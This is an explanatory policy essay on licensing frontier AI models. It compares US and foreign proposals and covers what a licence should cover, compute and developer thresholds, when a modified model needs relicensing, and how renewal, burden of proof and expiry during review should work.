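# Licensing AI systems: renewal, revocation and the public registry

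## What an AI licence is and where proposals for one stand

An AI licence is permission from a public authority that a developer must have to lawfully train or release a given AI system. Aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking have long operated under similar licences, but general-purpose AI mostly has not. As of December 2026, no statute in the United States requires a company to get the government's consent before releasing a model.

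Proposals for a licence usually concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable. Bills tend to identify these by the amount of computation used in training, with 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold. Most of the drafting effort since 2023 has gone into the initial decision on whether a company may go ahead. That decision soon goes out of date, because developers update their models, users find ways of getting more out of them, and testers learn to look for new problems. A licensing law therefore also has to settle how long a licence lasts, what evidence is needed to keep it, who can withdraw it, and what the public can look up.

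### Licence, registration, certification and voluntary commitment

Suppose a company has finished training a new model and wants to release it to the public on 1 March. Under a licensing law, it must first apply to an authority for a licence and submit its safety evidence. If the authority refuses or has not answered by 1 March, the company cannot legally release the model.

Registration is a lighter duty than licensing. The company files information with an authority, perhaps the model's name and the amount of computation used to train it, and may then release the model even if the authority objects. Under the registration law, the company commits an offence if it fails to file, but not if it releases a dangerous model.

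In certification, an auditor, often a private one, checks the model or the company's procedures against a published standard and attests that they meet it. The company can still release the model on 1 March without the certificate, unless another law or an important customer requires one. A voluntary commitment is weaker still. The company promises in public to test its models for risks such as helping with biological weapons. If it skips the tests, its reputation may suffer, but it doesn't need an official's approval to release the model.

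People who write about AI policy do not always distinguish licensing from registration. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body that then makes them follow certain practices, but this would also describe a register with rules attached. If a company may go ahead when the authority has said nothing, it does not need a licence.

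### The case for acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers, makes the fullest early argument for licensing frontier models. It starts from three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Capabilities also spread, because outsiders can steal a model, or download it if the developer has published its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

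All this makes punishment after the event a poor tool. A fine works if somebody notices the breach and stopping it still does some good. Neither is assured when testers have missed the capability, and stopping the breach does no good once copies of the weights are on computers all over the world.

Anderljung and colleagues set out the options in order of strictness. Voluntary standards and certification build up expertise that any regulator will need, but they doubt that these suffice on their own. Reporting duties keep the regulator informed. A supervisory authority with powers to investigate and fine goes further, though it "penalizes non-compliance after the fact". Only a licence takes effect beforehand. In industries that already use licences, the holder must also report regularly to the government and follow safety rules for as long as it carries on the activity.

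The white paper's plan for AI briefly includes the same idea. A developer would get and keep a licence to deploy a model by demonstrating compliance with a set of safety standards. The passage on licensing doesn't specify how long a licence would last or the procedure for keeping it. Elsewhere, the white paper recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a deployed model comes to light, but this recommendation doesn't set a timetable.

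They also think licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 met that bar. It is now easier to argue that the evidence points to such harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites recent breaches involving AI agents as a reason to expect new cybersecurity bills. Whether other approaches are inadequate is hard to judge, because the American laws that try lighter ones are either less than a year old or not yet in effect.

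One more thing bears on how to read the white paper. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that a licence would bind but might also shelter from competition. (Authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim.)

### The case against

The main objection to licensing is that an official can refuse a licence before anyone can reliably measure what that decision should be based on. Supporters concede much of this. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Smith, who favours licensing, says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy and that leading developers still discover safety problems after release. Without agreed measurements, the authority has to rely on its own judgement.

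The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, offered Congress a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (*Release*, 2024). Under the bill, officials would have scored each application for a permit. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, read the bill clause by clause and supported most of its aims, but he objected to the scoring. The score would depend partly on the applicant's resources and reputation, so a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. He thought this could become a way to shut out newcomers, or a businessman whom the government of the day disliked. He also worried that a company could train an expensive model and then lose the right to deploy it for reasons it could not have predicted.

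A long application is also harder for a small developer than for a large one, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent. They expect an incompetent regulator to depend on the industry for knowledge and gradually adopt its views. They add that premature rules may fix in place a mistaken understanding of the technology.

Licensing also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The argument depends on treating the release of a model as speech. thezvi dismissed the comment as crying wolf. Nobody knows how a court would rule on a federal licence for frontier models, because Congress has never enacted one.

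Much of the disagreement is about whether it is worse to refuse a safe model or to approve a dangerous one. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have let a refused company appeal to a board and then go to court. thezvi thought this was backwards, because the priority in a criminal trial is to protect the innocent defendant, whereas the priority here should be never to let through a dangerous model. Someone who expects the harms to be modest and reversible will want the appeals, and will probably not want the licence at all. Poor tests do not settle this disagreement, but they do affect what form a licence should take. An authority that cannot be confident in its first decision has good reason to make that decision provisional and review it when there is better evidence.

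Some recent proposals aim to require testing without giving the government a veto over release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation under which a government body would have to evaluate a frontier model before release but could not block it (annotated version, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies instead on binding federal safety standards, with a residual power to intervene when those standards fail to keep up with a threat. Under OpenAI's plan, the company could release its model on 1 March over the evaluator's objections.

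### The proposals compared

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is an American proposal that comes close to a licence and has a complete statutory text. It reached the Senate in December 2024, and AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has a copy. The bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with powers over models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

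The developer first tests its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation the office designed. It then notifies the office and sends it the results. The under secretary in charge may open a review, has 90 days to complete it, and may prohibit deployment after finding that the developer has not done enough to reduce those risks. The developer can request a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to ten years in prison, and other breaches of the act carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

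Strictly speaking, this is a duty to notify, backed by a veto. The under secretary does not have to review anything, and deployment is unlawful only if the under secretary prohibits it or the developer skips the test and the notice. The veto also applies only to a developer that is seeking to deploy. The act sets no expiry date for the clearance, requires no renewal, and gives no power to revoke it after deployment. It also does not specify when an updated model counts as a new one and needs another notice.

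The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill is stricter and much more elaborate. According to thezvi, it sorts systems into tiers. A company training a "medium-concern" system, initially one above 10²⁴ operations, registers its plan in advance and tests the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any one of a set of benchmarks, it becomes "high-concern", and the company must stop training and report it. The company then needs permits rather than just registration, with separate ones for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Panels of three randomly picked officials decide on applications within 60 days.

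A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act, which would exempt systems with limited applications and developers spending less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would first have to confirm that a developer's safeguards were adequate. A new federal office would then review the audit, and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The group's website is now an archive of its past work, so the bill may no longer have an organisation promoting it.

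Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in 2023 that, Smith reports, calls for licensing advanced AI models. The campaign group ControlAI proposes separate licences for training, large computing facilities and applications. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and would bar those who refuse from deploying their systems, but would not create a licence.

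In the table, "silent" means that the full text has no provision on the point. A dash leaves the point open.

| Proposal | What the licence covers | Term | Renewal | Who may revoke | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Advanced AI models | – | – | – | – |
| Center for AI Policy, model act of 2024 | Hardware, training, weights and deployment of high-concern systems | – | New permit for each substantial change | President may suspend permits in a declared emergency; revocation – | Yearly statistics to Congress |
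| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Deployment of models above 10²⁶ operations, by notice and possible veto | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yearly review statistics to Congress; silent on a public register |
| ControlAI's three licences | Training; computing facilities; applications | – | – | – | – |
| Center for AI Policy, model act of 2025 | Deployment of general-purpose systems that cost $1 billion or more to train | – | – | – | – |
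| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No licence; compulsory testing as a condition of deployment | – | – | – | – |

None of the provisions in the table requires annual renewal with updated safety evidence. The most relevant is the 2024 model act, which requires a company to apply again if it substantially alters the model or the group of people who may use it, or if it adds features that the training permit did not list. The agency does review its own thresholds and scoring criteria every year. Smith instead suggests that a licence should depend on continuous testing of the deployed model, which would keep producing new evidence without making the licence expire.

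### Where the law stands in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI development, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, but states have begun to legislate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI development, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the act, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified model. The developer carries out the yearly review itself, and no authority then decides whether the model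 may stay on the market.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a separate section on disclosure by large frontier developers. ARI counted three states with frontier safety statutes in August 2026. The third is presumably Illinois, since OpenAI's blueprint groups its S.B. 315 with the New York and California laws. Colorado's governor, by contrast, signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act on 14 May. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase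 State AI Laws* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new notice-based version removes important safety and testing requirements.

These are laws about disclosure and reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus across laws and bills that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The federal government has informal control over releases but no licensing statute to support it, and ARI criticises this control for relying on unspecified criteria.

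Abroad, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and manage the risks, which amounts to registration with added duties. China requires providers of many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. This is closer to permission, but it applies to the service offered to the public. Neither is a licence for frontier models themselves, though some other country may have a licensing statute.

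The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. They had circulated a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists developers' duties, which grow with the size of the developer: model cards (standard descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The bill's licences would go to the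 private organisations that verify developers' safety measures. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model by emergency order.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The July version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revision would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan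 may go ahead without him. These accounts of the revision do not mention a licence for models or their developers.

Crowell & Moring's survey of other bills and plans includes a few that are closer to a licence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy "unauthorized systems", which implies that someone would authorise systems. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, also at the planning stage, would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown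 after certain catastrophic incidents.

The remaining measures in the survey rely on testing, standards, reporting or liability:

- Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the testing and verification of models.
- Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for the secure use of AI agents.
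- Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would support voluntary reporting of flaws.
- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

All bills still pending in the current Congress, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, will expire when it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act expired the same way, two weeks after it was introduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, while the president will be a Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to push for legislation on frontier model safety, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

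## What is licensed: the developer, the model or the deployment

A licence can cover a company, one of its models, or a single deployment, meaning one use of a model or one way of making it available. Suppose a developer has a large model that runs a public chatbot and a tool that summarises patient records for hospitals, and a smaller model that writes software. Testers then find that the chatbot gives users serious help with making a pathogen. If each deployment has its own licence, the authority can close the chatbot and keep the hospital tool running. If the licence covers the model, revoking it shuts down the hospital tool too. If the licence covers the company, revoking it also stops the coding model, even though nobody has found fault with it.

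What officials review at renewal also depends on what is licensed. For a deployment licence, they look at how the model has behaved in that use, with those users and safeguards. For a model licence, they look at what the model can do in any use. For a company licence, they look mainly at the firm's security, testing and management. A company with forty deployments would face forty renewals if each deployment were licensed, but one if the company were. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that frequent renewals would add to a licensing body's burden, and they expect the number of systems that need a licence to grow.

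Most of the proposals discussed would license deployment. One exception is a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would require "dominant" platform companies, including those offering generative AI, to hold a licence to operate. Each company's senior executives would have to certify every year that it was complying with its duties.

A deployment licence does nothing about a model that is stolen during training or that the developer uses only internally. Smith therefore considers a chain of licences, using Microsoft and OpenAI as his example. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The chain covers more of the risk, but it also makes the companies depend on each other's conduct. If Microsoft lost its licence over poor security, OpenAI would have to stop training in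 those data centres even if it had followed every rule.

Older industries also split their permissions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design separately from the manufacture of copies, and how a nuclear developer needs permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. The aviation split applies only partly to AI, because copying a model requires no manufacturing. Copies of a model differ in who runs them, which tools they can use and what safeguards surround them, and a deployment licence is the natural place to address those differences.

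### The argument for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should mainly target the large companies that develop frontier AI. They don't say how strict the rules should be, and the options they consider range from disclosure duties to oversight like that of nuclear plants. But their reasons for targeting companies apply to a licence as much as to lighter rules.

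The first difficulty is picking out the right models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a Californian bill set as its threshold that year. Reasoning models also do better with more computing time for each answer, which a threshold on training computation does not measure. Caputo (2025) warns that rules built around pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, will become less effective as companies rely on it less.

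Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation used to produce artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may have no clear end.

Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government would like to steal, or might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and the other is much weaker but trained on dangerous biological data. The serious risk comes from using them together, which is a problem for model licences because each model could pass its own renewal.

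They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug already on the market does not usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Their sample trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

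### The reply that models differ

A company licence is weak evidence about the safety of any particular model, because careful developers can still produce a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training computation is currently the best metric for finding the general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with their capabilities and risks. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also preferred computation, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, and wanted a threshold that is clear, measurable and verifiable.

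The o1-mini example weakens the case for using computation as the measure, but it does not show that models are equally dangerous. The two models Ball and Ramakrishnan compare differ considerably in what they can do. They also concede that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those developers.

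Revocation is another reason to keep some control over individual models. An authority that can only withdraw a company's whole licence will hesitate to do so over one faulty product, especially if hospitals or government departments rely on its other products, and the company will know this. The best arrangement is probably a company licence with separate conditions for each model and its riskier uses, so that officials can stop one model without closing the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows for this, since they accept that some duties will apply to particular models.

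### Why a model's lifetime matters

If a model licence lasts one year, a developer may replace the model in its main product before the licence comes up for renewal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may be an example. It came out in April 2026, and OpenAI was apparently due to remove it from ChatGPT in October. Successors can arrive quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months.

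A slow review makes the mismatch worse. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2018. At that pace, officials would still be reading the first application when the company withdrew the model in the example. (Reviews took far longer in the late 1980s, but researchers found that the FDA may have saved time partly by relying on less evidence.)

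A model can stay in use after it has been replaced in the main product. Other companies may still reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it. A renewal might then deal mostly with these remaining uses, while the replacement serves most of the public under a different licence. A company licence avoids this problem because it continues from one model to the next. Shortening the term of a model licence would help somewhat but would require more reviews.

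### When a changed model needs a new licence

Model and deployment licences both need a rule for which updates require a fresh application. Developers will be slow to fix faults if every small change requires one, but if almost no changes do, a company can keep its licence while the model turns into something the authority never assessed. Guha and colleagues regard this as a particular difficulty for licensing, because the licence decides whether the product may be on the market.

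Few people would say that a model's licence covers a replacement trained from scratch. But developers also build models by training existing ones further or combining them, and the new weights may behave almost exactly like the old ones. If every change to the weights required a new licence, developers would need one even for trivial corrections.

Fine-tuning, extra training on a narrower set of data, can be one of those corrections or give the model a new skill. Who does it also matters, because a developer that lets customers fine-tune a model gives up some control over how it behaves, even though the developer's own copy stays the same.

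Adding tools to a model does not change its weights, but a model that could only write text becomes a different sort of product once it can run code or make payments. Guha and colleagues point out that officials may find a model to be below a capability threshold, then discover that it exceeds the threshold when it is connected to certain software or prompted differently. A licence that identifies a model only by its weights would not reflect these changes.

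Once a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can alter the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. It makes sense to require a new decision for this release, even if the model itself is unchanged and the authority has already approved it for use through an API.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers several of these changes. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a new feature. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to issue more precise criteria. Large developers would also have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A qualifying change would trigger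 a disclosure but wouldn't require new permission.

The definition covers changes to how a model is deployed much better than changes to the model itself. If a developer retrains a model and it becomes much better at finding software vulnerabilities, but the developer offers it to the same customers with the same features, then on a literal reading the deployment hasn't changed. The bill's computation threshold, by contrast, uses the same phrase for something closer to retraining, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Under Secretary's criteria could clarify this, but a licensing law would do better to name both kinds of change.

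The EU AI Act defines the same phrase differently, as a change made to an AI system after it has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Retraining the model in the example could therefore count if the model were part of a high-risk system and the retraining affected compliance. But the act uses the term mainly in its high-risk rules and does not set up a relicensing test for frontier models in general.

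### Approving updates in advance

Under the European test, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it and the first assessment covered it. The FDA has developed a similar idea for medical devices, called a Predetermined Change Control Plan.

Suppose a manufacturer makes software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans. In its original application to the FDA, it describes the updates it expects to make, such as retraining on newer scans, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves this plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. According to Guha and colleagues, a plan under the FDA's 2023 proposal could cover limited updates over time but not a move to a new setting or patient population. A manufacturer that wanted to use its adult stroke software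 on children would have to go back to the FDA.

The FDA's approach fits AI better than a licence that treats the approved version as final. Guha and colleagues note that a system's performance can decline over time or when it is used on a new population, so a rule that blocks updates can cause harm. They also doubt that the FDA's approach would transfer easily to frontier models, which have far more uses than a medical device with a narrow purpose.

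The stroke software has one job, so the manufacturer can test whether an update makes it better or worse at that job. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know which abilities an update will affect. A plan that pre-approved "further reinforcement learning" could let through a large jump in capability, since o1 owed much of its improvement to that method. It would be safer to approve updates according to their measured results. The developer could correct errors freely as long as the model stayed within agreed limits on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests, but would have to reapply if the model exceeded one of those limits or gained a new class of tools, or before releasing its weights. This approach still depends on the tests, so the authority would need to be able to change them during the life of the plan.

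### Who needs a licence in the first place

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold that a law can use. They are based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's capabilities, or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). Current laws mostly combine training computation with the developer's finances.

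*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) compares several legal definitions of frontier AI. New York's law originally covered distilled models (smaller models that learn from the outputs of larger ones) and set a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but amendments in March 2026 dropped both and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition.

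| Law or proposal | Model threshold | Developer threshold | Changing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for the strictest rules | Yearly reassessment |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10²⁵ operations, which a developer can rebut | None | The Commission may amend it |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | May only go up |
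| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | May only go up |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | New legislation or rules |

Fixed computation thresholds go out of date quickly. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research group, of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the lower European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so the same threshold can catch too many harmless models and miss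 some dangerous ones. Maldonado would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on capabilities. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* more modestly proposes using computation only to decide which models get a closer look.

The FRONTIER Act deals with only half of this problem, because it would let the Under Secretary raise the computation threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold.

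Thresholds are also the usual reply to the objection that licensing protects large firms. Guha and colleagues support the objection with evidence from other licensed fields. One study they cite put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure includes research and development, so it shows only that a heavily licensed industry can be very expensive to enter, not how much it costs to get a licence. They also cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability of occupational licensing in health care.

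If the law exempts smaller companies, most of the direct cost falls on firms that can afford it. Ripon Advance reported that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended it on this ground, saying that it focuses on a handful of companies. This is a good argument for new companies, but it is weaker for a company that grows past the threshold and has to take on the full set of duties just as it starts to compete with the leaders.

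There may also be too few assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the pseudonymous newsletter amuse on X, accepts that the FRONTIER Act spares small laboratories but warns of a shortage of independent organisations to assess the largest developers. If only a few qualify, a company could wait months for an appointment. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, but the same risk would apply to any licence that depended on outside assessors.

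Exempting small companies reduces safety, because a firm's finances are a poor guide to what its models can do. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a law like the Warren–Graham bill, which applies to companies with many users and high sales, could have missed it. Similarly, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on a frontier model but had not yet sold anything would not count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill requires both the spending and the revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is based only on spending, so it would cover that laboratory in any year when it spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion.

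## The renewal cycle and how long a licence should last

If a licence has no end date, the authority has to act to end it. Officials must notice that something has changed, gather evidence and open a case against the developer. A fixed-term licence expires unless the developer provides evidence that the system is still acceptably safe.

No American law sets out a renewal procedure for frontier models, but renewal in other licensed industries follows a fairly standard sequence. Suppose the company that released its model on 1 March holds a one-year licence.

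### One renewal, from filing to appeal

The law needs a filing date that leaves officials enough time to finish their review before the licence ends. For this company, that date could be 1 December, three months before expiry. Other fields allow more or less time depending on how long their reviews take. For most licences from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), eCFR's *§ 2.109 Effect of timely renewal application* sets the deadline at 30 days before expiry. A separate rule for nuclear power plants long called for an application at least five years ahead. For European medicines with a time-limited authorisation, Abreu Advogados' *New rules on the validity of marketing authorisations for medicinal products* gives a lead time of nine months. Nine months would make little sense for a one-year AI licence, because the company would have to apply by 1 June, after holding the licence for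 only three months.

On 1 December the company submits its evidence file, which contains an updated safety demonstration and a list of what has changed since the last decision. If the company ran its tests in October, the results will be about five months old when the new term begins. The law should therefore require the company to report important new findings while officials are reviewing the file.

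An official then checks that the file is complete, without yet judging the quality of the evidence. This check matters because some laws protect a company against delay only if its application was complete. If officials could announce in February that the December file had lacked a document, the company would have almost no time to fix it. A short deadline solves this by requiring the authority to treat the file as complete if it has not objected within, say, two weeks.

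The review runs from mid-December to early February. Reviewers compare the new file with the old one, repeat some of the tests, look at incident reports, and check whether the company has kept to its licence conditions. They can go quickly over parts of the system that have not changed, unless someone has since found a new way to attack them.

Reviewers will have questions, and the company needs time to answer them. European medicines assessors stop the clock while they wait for answers, so an assessment with a 180-day limit can take much longer. On a one-year licence, a few pauses could push the review past the expiry date. A short licence is better suited to a fixed period for answers, after which officials decide using the information they have.

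By mid-February the authority has four options:

- It can renew the licence for another full year.
- It can renew it with new conditions, for example that only vetted laboratories may use the model for advanced biology.
- It can renew it for a shorter time, perhaps three months, if the evidence is promising but an important test is unfinished.
- It can refuse, and the company may then face sanctions if it keeps the model running.

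Officials can grant a shorter renewal instead of choosing between a full-year renewal and a shutdown, but only if the law allows it. During the negotiations on Europe's new medicines law, Austria suggested considering whether authorities should be able to limit the length of an authorisation at renewal as well as at the start, according to member states' comments published by the Council of the European Union.

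A company that is refused renewal can appeal, first to a more senior panel and then to a court. Appeals matter more at renewal than for a first licence because people already use the model. If a refusal takes effect immediately and is later found to be wrong, hospitals and businesses will have lost a tool needlessly. But a company with a dangerous model could keep it running for months if every appeal delayed the refusal. It seems better for the law to make refusals take effect without waiting for an appeal, and to let the panel or court pause one when the company shows that it has a strong case and that the delay is safe.

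### Who has to prove what

At renewal the developer is asking for permission, so it should have to show that its system still qualifies. If the authority wants to revoke a licence early, the authority has to make the case, and an American agency must usually first give the holder written notice and a chance to comply.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Officials can refuse to renew the licence if the developer bears the burden, but the model stays on the market if the authority does. A fixed term therefore gives officials a regular chance to act on serious doubts that would not be enough to revoke a licence.

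This could go too far, because nobody can prove that a large model lacks a capability. Testers can only report that they looked for it in certain ways and did not find it. An authority that insisted on certainty could refuse almost any model. Thezvi worried that a developer seeking a first permit could lose its investment unpredictably, and under such an authority that risk would recur every year.

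A fairer rule would split the burden of proof between the developer and officials. The developer would have to show what has changed and that the system is acceptably safe given those changes. Where nothing relevant has changed, officials would normally keep to their earlier findings and would have to explain any departure in writing. A new attack on the model's safeguards would count as a relevant change even if the developer had not changed the model.

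### When the authority is late

If the authority has not decided by 1 March, the model could probably stay in service in the United States. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, when a licence holder has made a "timely and sufficient application" for renewal, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency makes a final decision. States have similar rules, such as Maine's *§10002. Expiration*. The federal provision covers agencies in general, so it would apply to a federal AI licence unless Congress expressly provided otherwise.

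A company can lose this protection if it files late or leaves out required evidence. The protection also applies only to continuing activities. Running a chatbot clearly is one, but publishing a model's weights is closer to a single act, and a licence for one training run has nothing left to protect once the run is over. The federal provision refers to a final decision "by the agency", so it seems to cover an appeal inside the agency but not a later court case.

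The argument for continuation is that a company shouldn't have to close because officials are slow, but a continued licence can last for years. The owner of the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York City applied for renewal in 2007. One reactor's licence was due to expire in September 2013, and the reactor ran under the continuation rule until the NRC renewed the licence in 2018. Five extra years are a modest addition to a 40-year reactor licence, but the same delay would turn a one-year AI licence into a six-year one, resting by the end on evidence from six years earlier.

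Under the opposite rule, automatic lapse, the licence ends on its last day whether or not officials have finished their review. This gives developers a strong reason to file early and answer questions quickly, and no model stays on the market on old evidence just because of a backlog. But an authority that is short of staff, or that has political reasons to dislike a company, could take a model off the market by doing nothing. Officials who want to avoid this might approve a file they have not properly read, and that risk is greatest for the models that the most people rely on.

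Under the EU's AI Act, outside assessors called notified bodies issue certificates for some high-risk AI systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* reproduces one of the rules for when an assessor loses its official status while its certificates are still in use. A certificate can stay valid provisionally if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another assessor takes immediate responsibility for the system and completes its own assessment within 12 months. The authority may extend the provisional period by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

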